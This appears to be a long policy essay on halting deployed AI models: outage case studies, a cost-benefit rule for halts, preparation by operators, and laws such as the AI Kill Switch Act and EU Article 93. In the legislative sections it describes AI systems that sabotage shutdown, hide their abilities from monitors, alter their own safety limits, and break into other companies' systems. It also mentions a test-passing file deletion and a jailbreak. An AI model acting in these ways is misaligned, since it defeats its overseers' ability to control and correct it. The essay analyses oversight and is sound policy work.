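Users may reject a fallback model even if it has plenty of capacity and better test scores. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, subscribers protested, and OpenAI brought the older model back within days. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's traits, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways.

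OpenAI had already rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April because it flattered users. The version that returned in August was not that update, but the two episodes suggest that people may be fondest of the behavior that gives an operator reason to withdraw a model. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to whether the withdrawal was right.

Anthropic met similar resistance in July 2026, when it planned to remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions and charge for it by use. After an online backlash, it moved the date from July 7 to July 12, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). Shortly after that deadline passed, it extended access again, to July 19, The Free Press Journal (2026) reports.

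Both companies withdrew their models for commercial reasons and could give in to complaints without endangering anyone. An operator that withdraws a model because it is harmful will hear the same complaints. It can withstand them more easily if it has decided beforehand who may restore the model and what evidence they need.

### When the switch itself fails

An operator can halt a model quickly by sending one instruction to every region at once. In 2025, faulty instructions sent this way caused considerable damage at Google and at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites.

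Google's cloud uses a program called Service Control to check each request against the customer's permissions and quota. In May 2025, Google added code for a new kind of quota check, region by region, but the code couldn't run until a matching policy entry existed. On June 12, someone added such an entry with blank fields. Google's databases copied it to every region within seconds, and Service Control, which couldn't handle the blanks, crashed and restarted repeatedly. According to Google's incident report, engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had used a built-in off switch to disable the new check everywhere within about 40 minutes. In Iowa, the restarting copies of the program all read from the same database at once and overloaded it, so recovery took nearly three hours. Some products had trouble for longer.

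Google committed to rolling out such data gradually, releasing new code switched off, and making restarting programs wait for random intervals. It also planned to let requests through if the check itself failed.

Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025, began when a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows. The duplicates doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to tell bots from people. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network. The larger file exceeded a limit in the program that handles traffic, and the program crashed. By Cloudflare's account, most traffic was flowing again after about three hours and everything was working after just under six. Cloudflare promised to check its own files as strictly as it checks customers' input, and to add more global off switches for individual features.

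Less than three weeks later, on December 5, Cloudflare staff caused an outage by using an off switch to disable an internal testing tool. They had never applied the switch to that type of rule, and doing so exposed an old error in the program. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. Cloudflare then prioritized sending out configuration changes in stages.

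The same could happen with a list of blocked model names. An engineer who means to block "claude-fable-5" but enters only "claude-" could block every Claude model, much as GitHub accidentally removed most models from Copilot. An operator can limit the risk by sending the block to one small region first, waiting two minutes to check that the other models still respond, and then sending it everywhere. That wait is short compared with the four and a half hours that passed on June 12, 2026.

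Google's plan to let requests through when a check fails would be dangerous here. If the program can't read the list of blocked names, accepting every request would bring back the withdrawn model, while refusing every request would take down the whole service. A safer design keeps using the last working list until a valid one arrives.

### An intruder at the switch

Anyone who can stop a model everywhere can also cause a worldwide outage, so attackers have a reason to target that control. In spring 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in cPanel, software that hosting companies and their customers use to manage websites. The software gave its legitimate users a quick way to delete things, and the attackers used it too. In some cases they wiped entire sites and their backups, according to The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026).

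An intruder with access to an AI company's controls could demand a ransom, or switch off a model that security teams rely on just before attacking them. The intruder could also disable the switch so that staff can't stop a harmful model.

Requiring two people to approve a halt makes stolen credentials harder to misuse, but it slows the response to a real emergency at night. The operator can require more approval for actions that are harder to undo. One on-duty engineer might be allowed to suspend a model for an hour, while extending the suspension would take two people and deleting weights would take a longer procedure. A stolen password would then cause an hour's outage at worst. The backups also need separate credentials, so that someone who gains control of the halt switch can't destroy them too.

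### A rule for deciding

An operator should halt a model when the harm it expects to avoid is greater than the expected cost of halting. In symbols, the rule is to halt if:

p × s × H > C

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, H is the harm per day if it is real and the model stays on, s is the share of that harm a halt would prevent, and C is the cost of the halt per day. The share s is below 1 because some copies may keep running and people can turn to similar models.

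Suppose H is $500 million, s is 80 percent and C is $20 million. If p is 10 percent, a halt avoids an expected $40 million a day and costs $20 million, so the operator should halt. The break-even probability is C/(s × H), or 5 percent.

A partial restriction can change whether a full halt is worth its cost. Suppose the operator can block just the dangerous function, which prevents 60 percent of the harm and costs $2 million a day. The table shows the expected net benefit per day of each option.

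| Probability that the danger is real | Full halt | Partial restriction | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −$18 million | −$0.5 million | Neither |
| 2% | −$12 million | $4 million | Restrict |
| 10% | $20 million | $28 million | Restrict |
| 30% | $100 million | $88 million | Halt |

If the operator can restrict the model instead, a full halt is best only above 18 percent, compared with 5 percent if it can't. The restriction is worth imposing from about 0.7 percent. An operator that has prepared a restriction can therefore act sooner and will need to shut the model down less often.

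Part of a halt's cost, in broken work and lost trust, comes all at once, so the length of the investigation can determine whether to halt now or wait. Suppose that part is $30 million, p is still 10 percent, and partial restriction is not an option. If the investigation will settle the question in one day, halting now has an expected cost of $60 million, made up of the $30 million, $20 million for a day's halt, and $10 million in harm that the halt fails to prevent. Waiting has an expected cost of $53 million, made up of $50 million in harm and a 10 percent chance of paying the $30 million tomorrow, so the operator should wait. If the investigation will take two days, halting costs $90 million and waiting costs $103 million, so the operator should halt immediately.

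In these sums, every day is equally harmful. If most of the damage comes in the first hours, for example because someone is using the model to break into a hospital network, a halt that takes a day to carry out prevents very little of it, so s is lower.

H is the hardest number to estimate. A 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $10 billion a day would justify the same halt four times over, but nobody can measure a probability that small for something that has never happened. So two careful people can apply the rule to the same facts and disagree about whether to halt.

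Much of the dispute over Fable 5 was about s. If weaker models could give an attacker the same help, as Anthropic maintained, halting Fable 5 prevented almost nothing, even if the jailbreak was real. If the jailbreak gave an attacker more help than weaker models could, as officials feared, both s and H were large. They would have learned more by testing whether the technique worked on more dangerous requests than by arguing further about whether it existed.

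The rule also adds up losses that fall on different people. A developer takes full account of its own lost sales but may barely consider harm to strangers, while an official who will be blamed for an attack may give little weight to customers' broken software.

### Halting early on weak evidence

The argument for suspending a model before there is proof of danger is that an operator can end a mistaken suspension within hours but can't undo a theft or an attack. The proof is often the damage itself, so an operator that waits for proof will usually act too late.

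Companies in other fields do act this way. In July 2026, Progress, the maker of the file-sharing service ShareFile, told customers to shut down certain Windows servers and disabled access to the affected accounts. It cited a credible external threat but had no sign that anyone had reached customers' data, according to a July edition of The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026). David Sacks defended the halt of Fable 5 similarly, in posts that Willing quotes. He wrote that Anthropic was responsible for patching any vulnerability, "big or small", and that the company had called for regulation of Mythos.

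Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic objected to recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak. Testers will keep finding narrow jailbreaks, so a government that treats each one as an emergency will order many unnecessary halts.

Under the decision rule, an operator that halts at the 5 percent break-even point will be wrong 19 times out of 20, but the harm prevented by the one correct halt will offset the losses from all 20. This assumes that the twentieth halt does no more damage than the first. After several false alarms, customers may move to models that nobody can switch off. Gloster warned that a blunt restriction can push people toward workarounds in "less transparent channels". A legal expert who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government feared that developers would stop sharing models with government testers if a disputed result could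 shut down a product. That would further weaken the evidence about the next danger.

One reply is to make early halts short. A suspension that ends after 48 hours unless someone produces better evidence limits the harm from each mistake. This works only if investigators can finish in time, and the review of Amazon's report took more than two weeks. Another reply is to begin with a restriction, which is less disruptive when the alarm is false. Restricting one function would not have satisfied an order about foreign nationals, but officials could have asked for that restriction before writing the order if they and Anthropic had agreed on which requests to block.

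These replies support a brief suspension on weak evidence better than they support one that lasted until June 30. Officials may have been right to want Fable 5 off on the evening of June 12, but the case for keeping it off everywhere arguably became much weaker once other models had reproduced the results.

### Preparing for a halt

Preparation lowers C, which makes a halt easier to justify. Customers can start by listing the models each of their processes depends on and deciding what each process will use instead. Darren Guccione and Gary Barlet, who both work for security companies, recommend this in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

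A fallback model needs testing on the actual work. Kim heard on June 11 that Fable 5 would go away in ten days, and he planned a good test in which Fable would write the documentation and an answer key, and a new Opus session would then try to do the tasks with only the code and the documents. He was one day into this plan when the order came. His system turned out to depend on Fable's habit of checking the source code. The help text for the system's main tool was out of date and incorrectly stated that a certain command did not exist. Fable checked the code and ran the command anyway, but Opus relied on the help text and stopped. Comparing test scores would not have revealed this dependence, but one afternoon with Fable switched off probably would have.

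A second provider protects against problems at the first, although it may be affected too if a halt order covers several companies. It may also be overloaded if the first provider's other customers all switch to it at once. A customer that can't tolerate the risk of overload has to pay for reserved capacity. Operators can also keep spare capacity, but it is expensive. In the earlier example, the fallback fleet was short by 100 requests a second, and covering that gap would mean keeping a tenth more hardware idle all year for a rare event. An operator can instead decide in advance which work will wait. Batch jobs can usually run a day later, and pausing them frees machines for customers who need an answer now.

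Agents need places where they can stop safely. An agent that is moving a company's records from one database to another should work in small steps and, after each one, record what it has done and what comes next so that a person or another model can take over. When a halt comes, it should finish or reverse the current step and start no new one. The software that runs the agent should enforce this, since the model may be cut off mid-sentence. That software should also record which model answered each request and pause when the model changes, which would have kept Opus's work from being recorded as Fable's in Kim's logs.

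Scheduled jobs need their own control. Kim had to find his timers one by one and still missed one. If every job has to check a central list for permission each time it starts, an operator can stop them all with one change to the list.

Few organizations seem ready. ITPro reports that Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 percent of organizations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security software, so it has an interest in a high figure, but Kim was not ready either, even though he had spent his career on reliable software.

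Netflix is known for switching off parts of its service during working hours to see whether the rest keeps running. A developer could do the same with a model that has few users, blocking it on every channel and timing each step, including how long cloud partners take to respond. Planned retirements are a convenient time for this, because the model is being shut down anyway and customers have had notice. The developer should also practice bringing a model back, since some calls to Fable 5 still failed after it returned to Bedrock.

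## Who may order a halt, and what the law requires

Anthropic disagreed with the order to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 but carried it out within five hours. A developer that finds a fault in its own model can act without an order, as OpenAI did when it rolled back GPT-4o. The law matters when a developer and a government disagree, or when one company wants to stop a model whose replicas another company runs.

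### What developers have promised

Developers wrote the earliest rules on withdrawal themselves. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered deployed models found to need stronger safeguards than they had. Anthropic promised to withdraw such a model and replace it with a less dangerous one if it could not put adequate interim measures in place, and to delete the weights if they were not secure enough. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve any interim measures.

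OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 mainly covers the decision to release a model. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also relies on internal review, and it says the company aims to tell governments if a model poses a serious risk to the public that the company has not reduced. None of these 2025 texts specifies how many hours a company has to remove a model from every channel.

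A company can drop such promises whenever it wants. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and it didn't need anyone's permission. The promises also don't bind cloud partners, whose duties depend on their contracts.

Some customers now put shutdown clauses in their contracts with AI vendors. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, attributes this to the slow pace of legislation. Such a clause can protect the customer that negotiated it, but it doesn't stop the model for anyone else.

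### Export controls

The June order used export-control law, which lets the Commerce Department require a license before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export", so the order could cover Anthropic's own foreign staff in America. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model on national security grounds, but doesn't identify the regulation behind it.

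The Commerce Department can tell a single company by letter that it needs a license for a particular item, without first publishing a rule. It did this with chip makers in 2022, and what Anthropic received is consistent with such a letter. The procedure is fast because it requires no hearing or published reasons. It is also hard to challenge, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export law from the statute companies normally use to contest federal agency decisions in court. That leaves companies mainly with constitutional claims.

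Export law did not fit the danger very well, because it separates foreigners from Americans and a jailbreak works equally well for both. As written, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost it. A developer that had checked passports could have obeyed the order and kept most of its American customers. Lawyers from Cravath, Swaine & Moore interviewed in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) said that restrictions on Mythos remained for organizations outside the US after the government lifted the controls on June 30.

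It is also unclear whether the export rules cover anything a foreign user of a hosted model receives. The weights stay in the data center, and only the answers cross the border. If an answer about cooking isn't an export of controlled technology, the government has to argue that access to the service is such an export, or that the user might ask for something more dangerous.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein took the June order as evidence that the US has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules on when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal. In a separate measure on June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test for identifying "covered frontier models" and a voluntary framework for their developers. The framework includes a 30-day period in which the government can examine a model before its wider release.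 Officials shortened this from 90 days in an earlier draft after the industry objected. The executive order does not specify when the government may withdraw a model that is already in use.

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the withdrawal of general-purpose AI models. Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows it, where "necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it. The Commission can also take the milder step of requesting that a provider meet its legal duties or, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about harm on a European scale, reduce the risk. The article sets no separate condition for the strongest measure, so the Commission has considerable discretion over when to use it.

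If a provider refuses the request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer commitments, and it can then make those commitments binding. The provider has a right to be heard and can go to the EU's courts. This procedure is much more extensive than the one Anthropic had in June, and it would probably take much longer.

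The power covers the EU market rather than machines located in the EU, so a provider could comply by refusing European customers while replicas in Ireland kept answering requests from New York. The request goes to the model's provider, so AWS or Google would become involved only when the provider asked them to block the model. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, but Article 93 applies both terms to models, so their meaning there will need interpretation.

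### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In an August interview, Lieu argued that Congress should pass the bill this year because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

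The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it runs such a system, offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Bhargava expects few companies to reach that threshold. Because the $500 million must have been earned in the previous calendar year, a start-up whose first model became dangerous within months of release would not be covered unless the Secretary of Homeland Security had changed the definition by rule.

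Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider milder measures, including slowing the system, disabling one ability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version, which is effectively a rollback. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

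The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
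- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorized access to its own weights

Most of these concern what a system does by itself, whereas Amazon's report on Fable 5 concerned what a person could get the model to do. Nobody had established that the model had caused any deaths or damage. The June order would therefore have been hard to justify under this bill. But the bill does not remove the Commerce Department's export powers, so a future administration could use them again.

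The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", while the attack began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and the unreleased model might not be a covered system. The sponsors could resolve this by limiting the exemption to events that stay inside the test.

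Elsewhere the triggers are very broad. The loss-of-control clause sets no minimum amount of harm, so it could cover a coding agent that deletes a file to make a test pass, since the agent has arguably pursued a goal its developer did not intend. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so such a case should lead to a minor measure or none, but the Secretary would decide what is proportionate.

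After receiving an order, the company would have to act "as soon as practicable". It would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn affected users where it could, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance through audits, operating data or inspections. Preserving the weights would keep the evidence and make it possible to restore the model, but it would also prevent the company from deleting a model it considered too dangerous to keep. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would have no direct access to a developer's servers.

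The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The bill would treat silence as a decision "in the negative", presumably a refusal. The order would stay in force meanwhile, so a company could spend a week under it before the official who issued it had to reconsider. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court. The bill would give customers who lost the model no right to petition. An order would not expire by itself.

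A company that defies an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company whose system brings in $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, far less than the maximum fine. A company whose system brings in $36.5 billion a year takes in $100 million a day and could pay the maximum fine with a fifth of that. The largest developers have more to fear from the bill's other remedy, which lets the Attorney General ask a federal court to intervene.

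Cloud hosts have no separate duty. AWS might itself count as a covered company if it earned enough from a model on Bedrock, since it operates the model there and sells access to it. Otherwise the order would go to the developer, which would have to ask AWS to comply, as Anthropic did in June. If AWS delayed, the developer could face fines for replicas it could not stop, although the Secretary would have to consider the developer's good-faith efforts when setting the amount.

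*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to systems that can cause catastrophic harm. On November 26, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu hopes to pass it before the current Congress ends, and in January he will join the leadership of a Democratic House.

### Other proposals in Congress

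The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the US to include a way to shut it down, but would let the developer decide when to use it. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and he proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy rejected that proposal, saying it would cause further delay.

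Paul's objection applies less to the House bill, because its cost and revenue thresholds would exclude almost every medical program. However, a medical program built on a covered model would still stop working if that model did. Feldgoise and colleagues link to two more proposals for AI kill switches, Senate bill S. 5417 and a House bill from Representative Kean.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Secretary could therefore act before an incident occurs, while the AI Kill Switch Act allows an order only after a covered incident. But a power over development doesn't clearly extend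 to a finished model that is already serving customers, so a law meant to cover both should mention both.

### California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on September 18, 2026. Chen (2026), in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*, reports that it called for an expert panel to develop new safety measures, so the order did not itself give anyone the power to stop a model. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown".

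The four-member panel, which includes Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, and the law scholar Gillian Hadfield, delivered its recommendations on November 18. The recommendations would let state officials order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reports that the power would also apply when a company is unable to act. It says the power is meant for exceptional dangers, such as a threat to lives or a major cyberattack. A company could appeal, but the order would remain in force while a court considered the case.

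The panel's proposal covers cloud companies in more detail than the House bill does. Developers would have to work with their cloud providers to prepare shutdown plans covering training, autonomous agents and users' access. Independent testers would regularly check that the plans work and that a model can't resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Under the House bill, officials would publish voluntary shutdown standards and inspect a company only after an order, so they could discover a faulty shutdown mechanism too late. The panel concedes that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, and it treats a complete shutdown as a last resort.

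These are recommendations to legislators, who can introduce bills starting December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic welcomed the report's contribution on matters such as independent evaluation, but the published comment from Tino Cuéllar, its chief global affairs officer, did not endorse the shutdown power.

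Congress could limit what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Shutdown orders are not on that list, so California might keep the power to stop a model but lose the audits and reports that officials would need to judge whether to use it. In a November 19 summary, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, instead proposed letting states keep laws that protect people better than the federal rules do. The sponsors had not published matching bill text when Broadband Breakfast reported on the summary a week later.

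| Measure | Trigger | Who gives the order | What must stop | Duties on cloud companies | Appeal | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | National security concern | Commerce Department | Access by foreign nationals | None separate in the June order | Limited access to the courts | In force; used June 12 and lifted June 30 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Measure is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | The model's availability on the EU market | None separate; the request goes to the provider | EU courts | Enforceable since August 2 |
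| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Whatever is proportionate, up to a full shutdown | None, unless the host is itself a covered company | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The system becomes uncontrollable | Its developer | The system | Duty falls on the developer | No government order to appeal | Fast-track attempt blocked September 16 |
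| California recommendations | Grave danger, and the company can't or won't act | State officials | Training, agents or access, as needed | Joint plans with developers | Courts, with the order in force meanwhile | Awaiting a bill |

### What a license for a data center could require

All these measures target the company behind the model. A government could also license large computing facilities and require their operators to prepare for a halt as a condition of the license. Officials would then know before an emergency who can carry out a halt and how to reach that person.

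A first step could be a register of the models that each facility hosts. Each entry would give a fingerprint of the weights file, every name customers use to call the model, the company that put it there and any parent model. The operator can fill this in for its own model service, but it can't see what customers run on rented servers, so they would have to declare their large models themselves. Someone hiding a copy would not declare it. A thief could also use the register to find valuable weights, which is a good reason to keep it at the facility and show it only to inspectors or in response to an order.

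The facility would also need a contact who answers at any hour, has the authority to block a model and knows how to do it. The contact must be able to confirm that the order is genuine, for example by calling the agency back on a number agreed beforehand.

Each step of a halt should have its own time limit. For example, a license might allow 15 minutes to acknowledge an order, an hour to start refusing requests, and a day to unload the replicas and report. Fable 5 stayed up for far more than an hour after the June order, but the technical work probably took little of that time. An hour still leaves time to try the block in one small region first. The one-hour limit would be too short for a rollback, which can take a day if the operator has little spare hardware.

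Rehearsals would show whether the operator can meet these limits. The operator could block a test model twice a year, once at night without warning, and record how long each step took. An inspector should also watch the operator restore the model, since an operator that has never done so may be reluctant to suspend one.

Closing a facility is a poor substitute for these preparations. Suppose 20 equal facilities serve a model and each is 70 percent busy. If the government closes one, the remaining 19 take over its requests and are about 74 percent busy. Some answers in progress fail, but most users notice nothing. After six closures, the other 14 are full and the service slows. Even after 19 closures, the last facility can answer some requests. To stop the model this way, a government has to close all 20, and some may be abroad. California could not impose conditions on the Irish and Japanese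 data centers where AWS offered Fable 5 in July, but it could order a developer based in San Francisco to withdraw the model everywhere.

Closing a facility also shuts down unrelated services unnecessarily. If the model uses 5 percent of the accelerators, the other 95 percent may be running hospital record systems, payments and other companies' models. Blocking the model's names and unloading its replicas stops the model while those services keep running.

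Cutting the power makes sense if nobody can control the software. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece against the House bill, opens with a scenario it considers science fiction, in which a rogue AI has changed its servers' passwords and locked out its controllers. An order to the developer would achieve nothing in that case, but the owner of the building could still disconnect the machines. This possibility justifies having a shutdown procedure of this kind ready, but not using it on a model whose operator can still stop it in the ordinary way.

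### Should governments have this power?

Supporters of a government power to order halts argue that developers may refuse or delay, that harm can spread faster than courts act, and that officials can judge the evidence. Public anxiety about AI helps their case. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. But people who share that worry can still doubt each of the three claims.

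The main evidence that a developer may refuse comes from June 2026, when officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 before they ordered it to. Developers also have a commercial reason to hesitate, because a company that halts alone may lose customers to competitors. But OpenAI paused its own work in September without an order, and Anthropic obeyed the June order while insisting that the government was wrong. Kennedy's bill depends on developers continuing to behave this way. Even occasional refusals would justify an emergency power, however, and a company that believes its model is safe will refuse in good faith.

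The case that governments would act faster than developers is weaker. OpenAI took about four days to start rolling back GPT-4o, but officials would have relied on OpenAI for most of their information. The House bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident, and an order might be pointless by then. California's panel wants reports within 48 hours, or within 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe. Without such short deadlines, a government could act quickly only when someone other than the developer raised the alarm, as Amazon did in June.

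An agent that is breaking into other companies' systems can do damage faster than a court can hold a full trial, which justifies acting before a hearing. It does not justify going weeks without one, because American judges can issue temporary orders within a day, sometimes after hearing only one side. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Under the House bill, a company could wait a week for an answer, which would cost $140 million at the $20 million a day assumed earlier for a halt. A law could make every order lapse after 72 hours unless a judge extended it, and let customers as well as the developer be heard. Officials could still stop a fast-moving attack, but they would have to produce their evidence soon afterward.

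On the record so far, the weakest part of the case is officials' ability to judge the evidence. In June they had about a day to assess Amazon's report, and older models later reproduced its results. The Cravath lawyers mention concerns that a few individuals make the decisions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly the contact for Amazon's warning, although he does not directly oversee AI testing. Supporters can reply that governments have intelligence that companies lack, and that the Commerce Department's own researchers were competent to test Fable 5's safeguards once they had time. Both points support giving those researchers a formal role in the decision.

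Klaassen and Frazier object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The House bill settles who decides, but it does not define "shut down", so a company could reasonably ask whether an order covers its internal use of a model or a customer's fine-tuned version. It is also difficult to set the standard for when a halt is justified. If the trigger is ten deaths, officials can count them, but they can act only after people have died. Allowing a halt when a catastrophe is "imminent" lets officials act in time, but relies on a prediction that experts may dispute. A law could allow a short suspension based on the prediction and require firmer evidence to extend it.

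Outside evaluators could supply some of that evidence, but they need to be independent of the companies they examine. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. California's panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them.

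Officials who can halt a model could use that power to punish its developer. Some observers suspected this in June, and outsiders could not tell whether they were right because the order came without published reasons. Anthropic has called for a transparent process set out in statute. It has an interest in rules that make it harder to shut down its products, but the same rules would protect its competitors and help officials show that they had acted in good faith. One drawback is that published evidence about a jailbreak can teach people to use it, though a judge could read the sensitive parts in private.

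The Trump administration opposes new regulation on different grounds. On September 14, after the heads of several AI companies had supported slower AI development, Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and warned that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress can't rush AI legislation. The concern about cost is reasonable, since a badly designed duty could burden companies whose products pose no such danger. But that concern is harder to reconcile with the administration's own actions in June, when it caused the broadest withdrawal of an AI model so far. Under export law, it could do that again without meeting any of the conditions in the House bill, so a statute that replaced this power would restrict the government as well as the companies.
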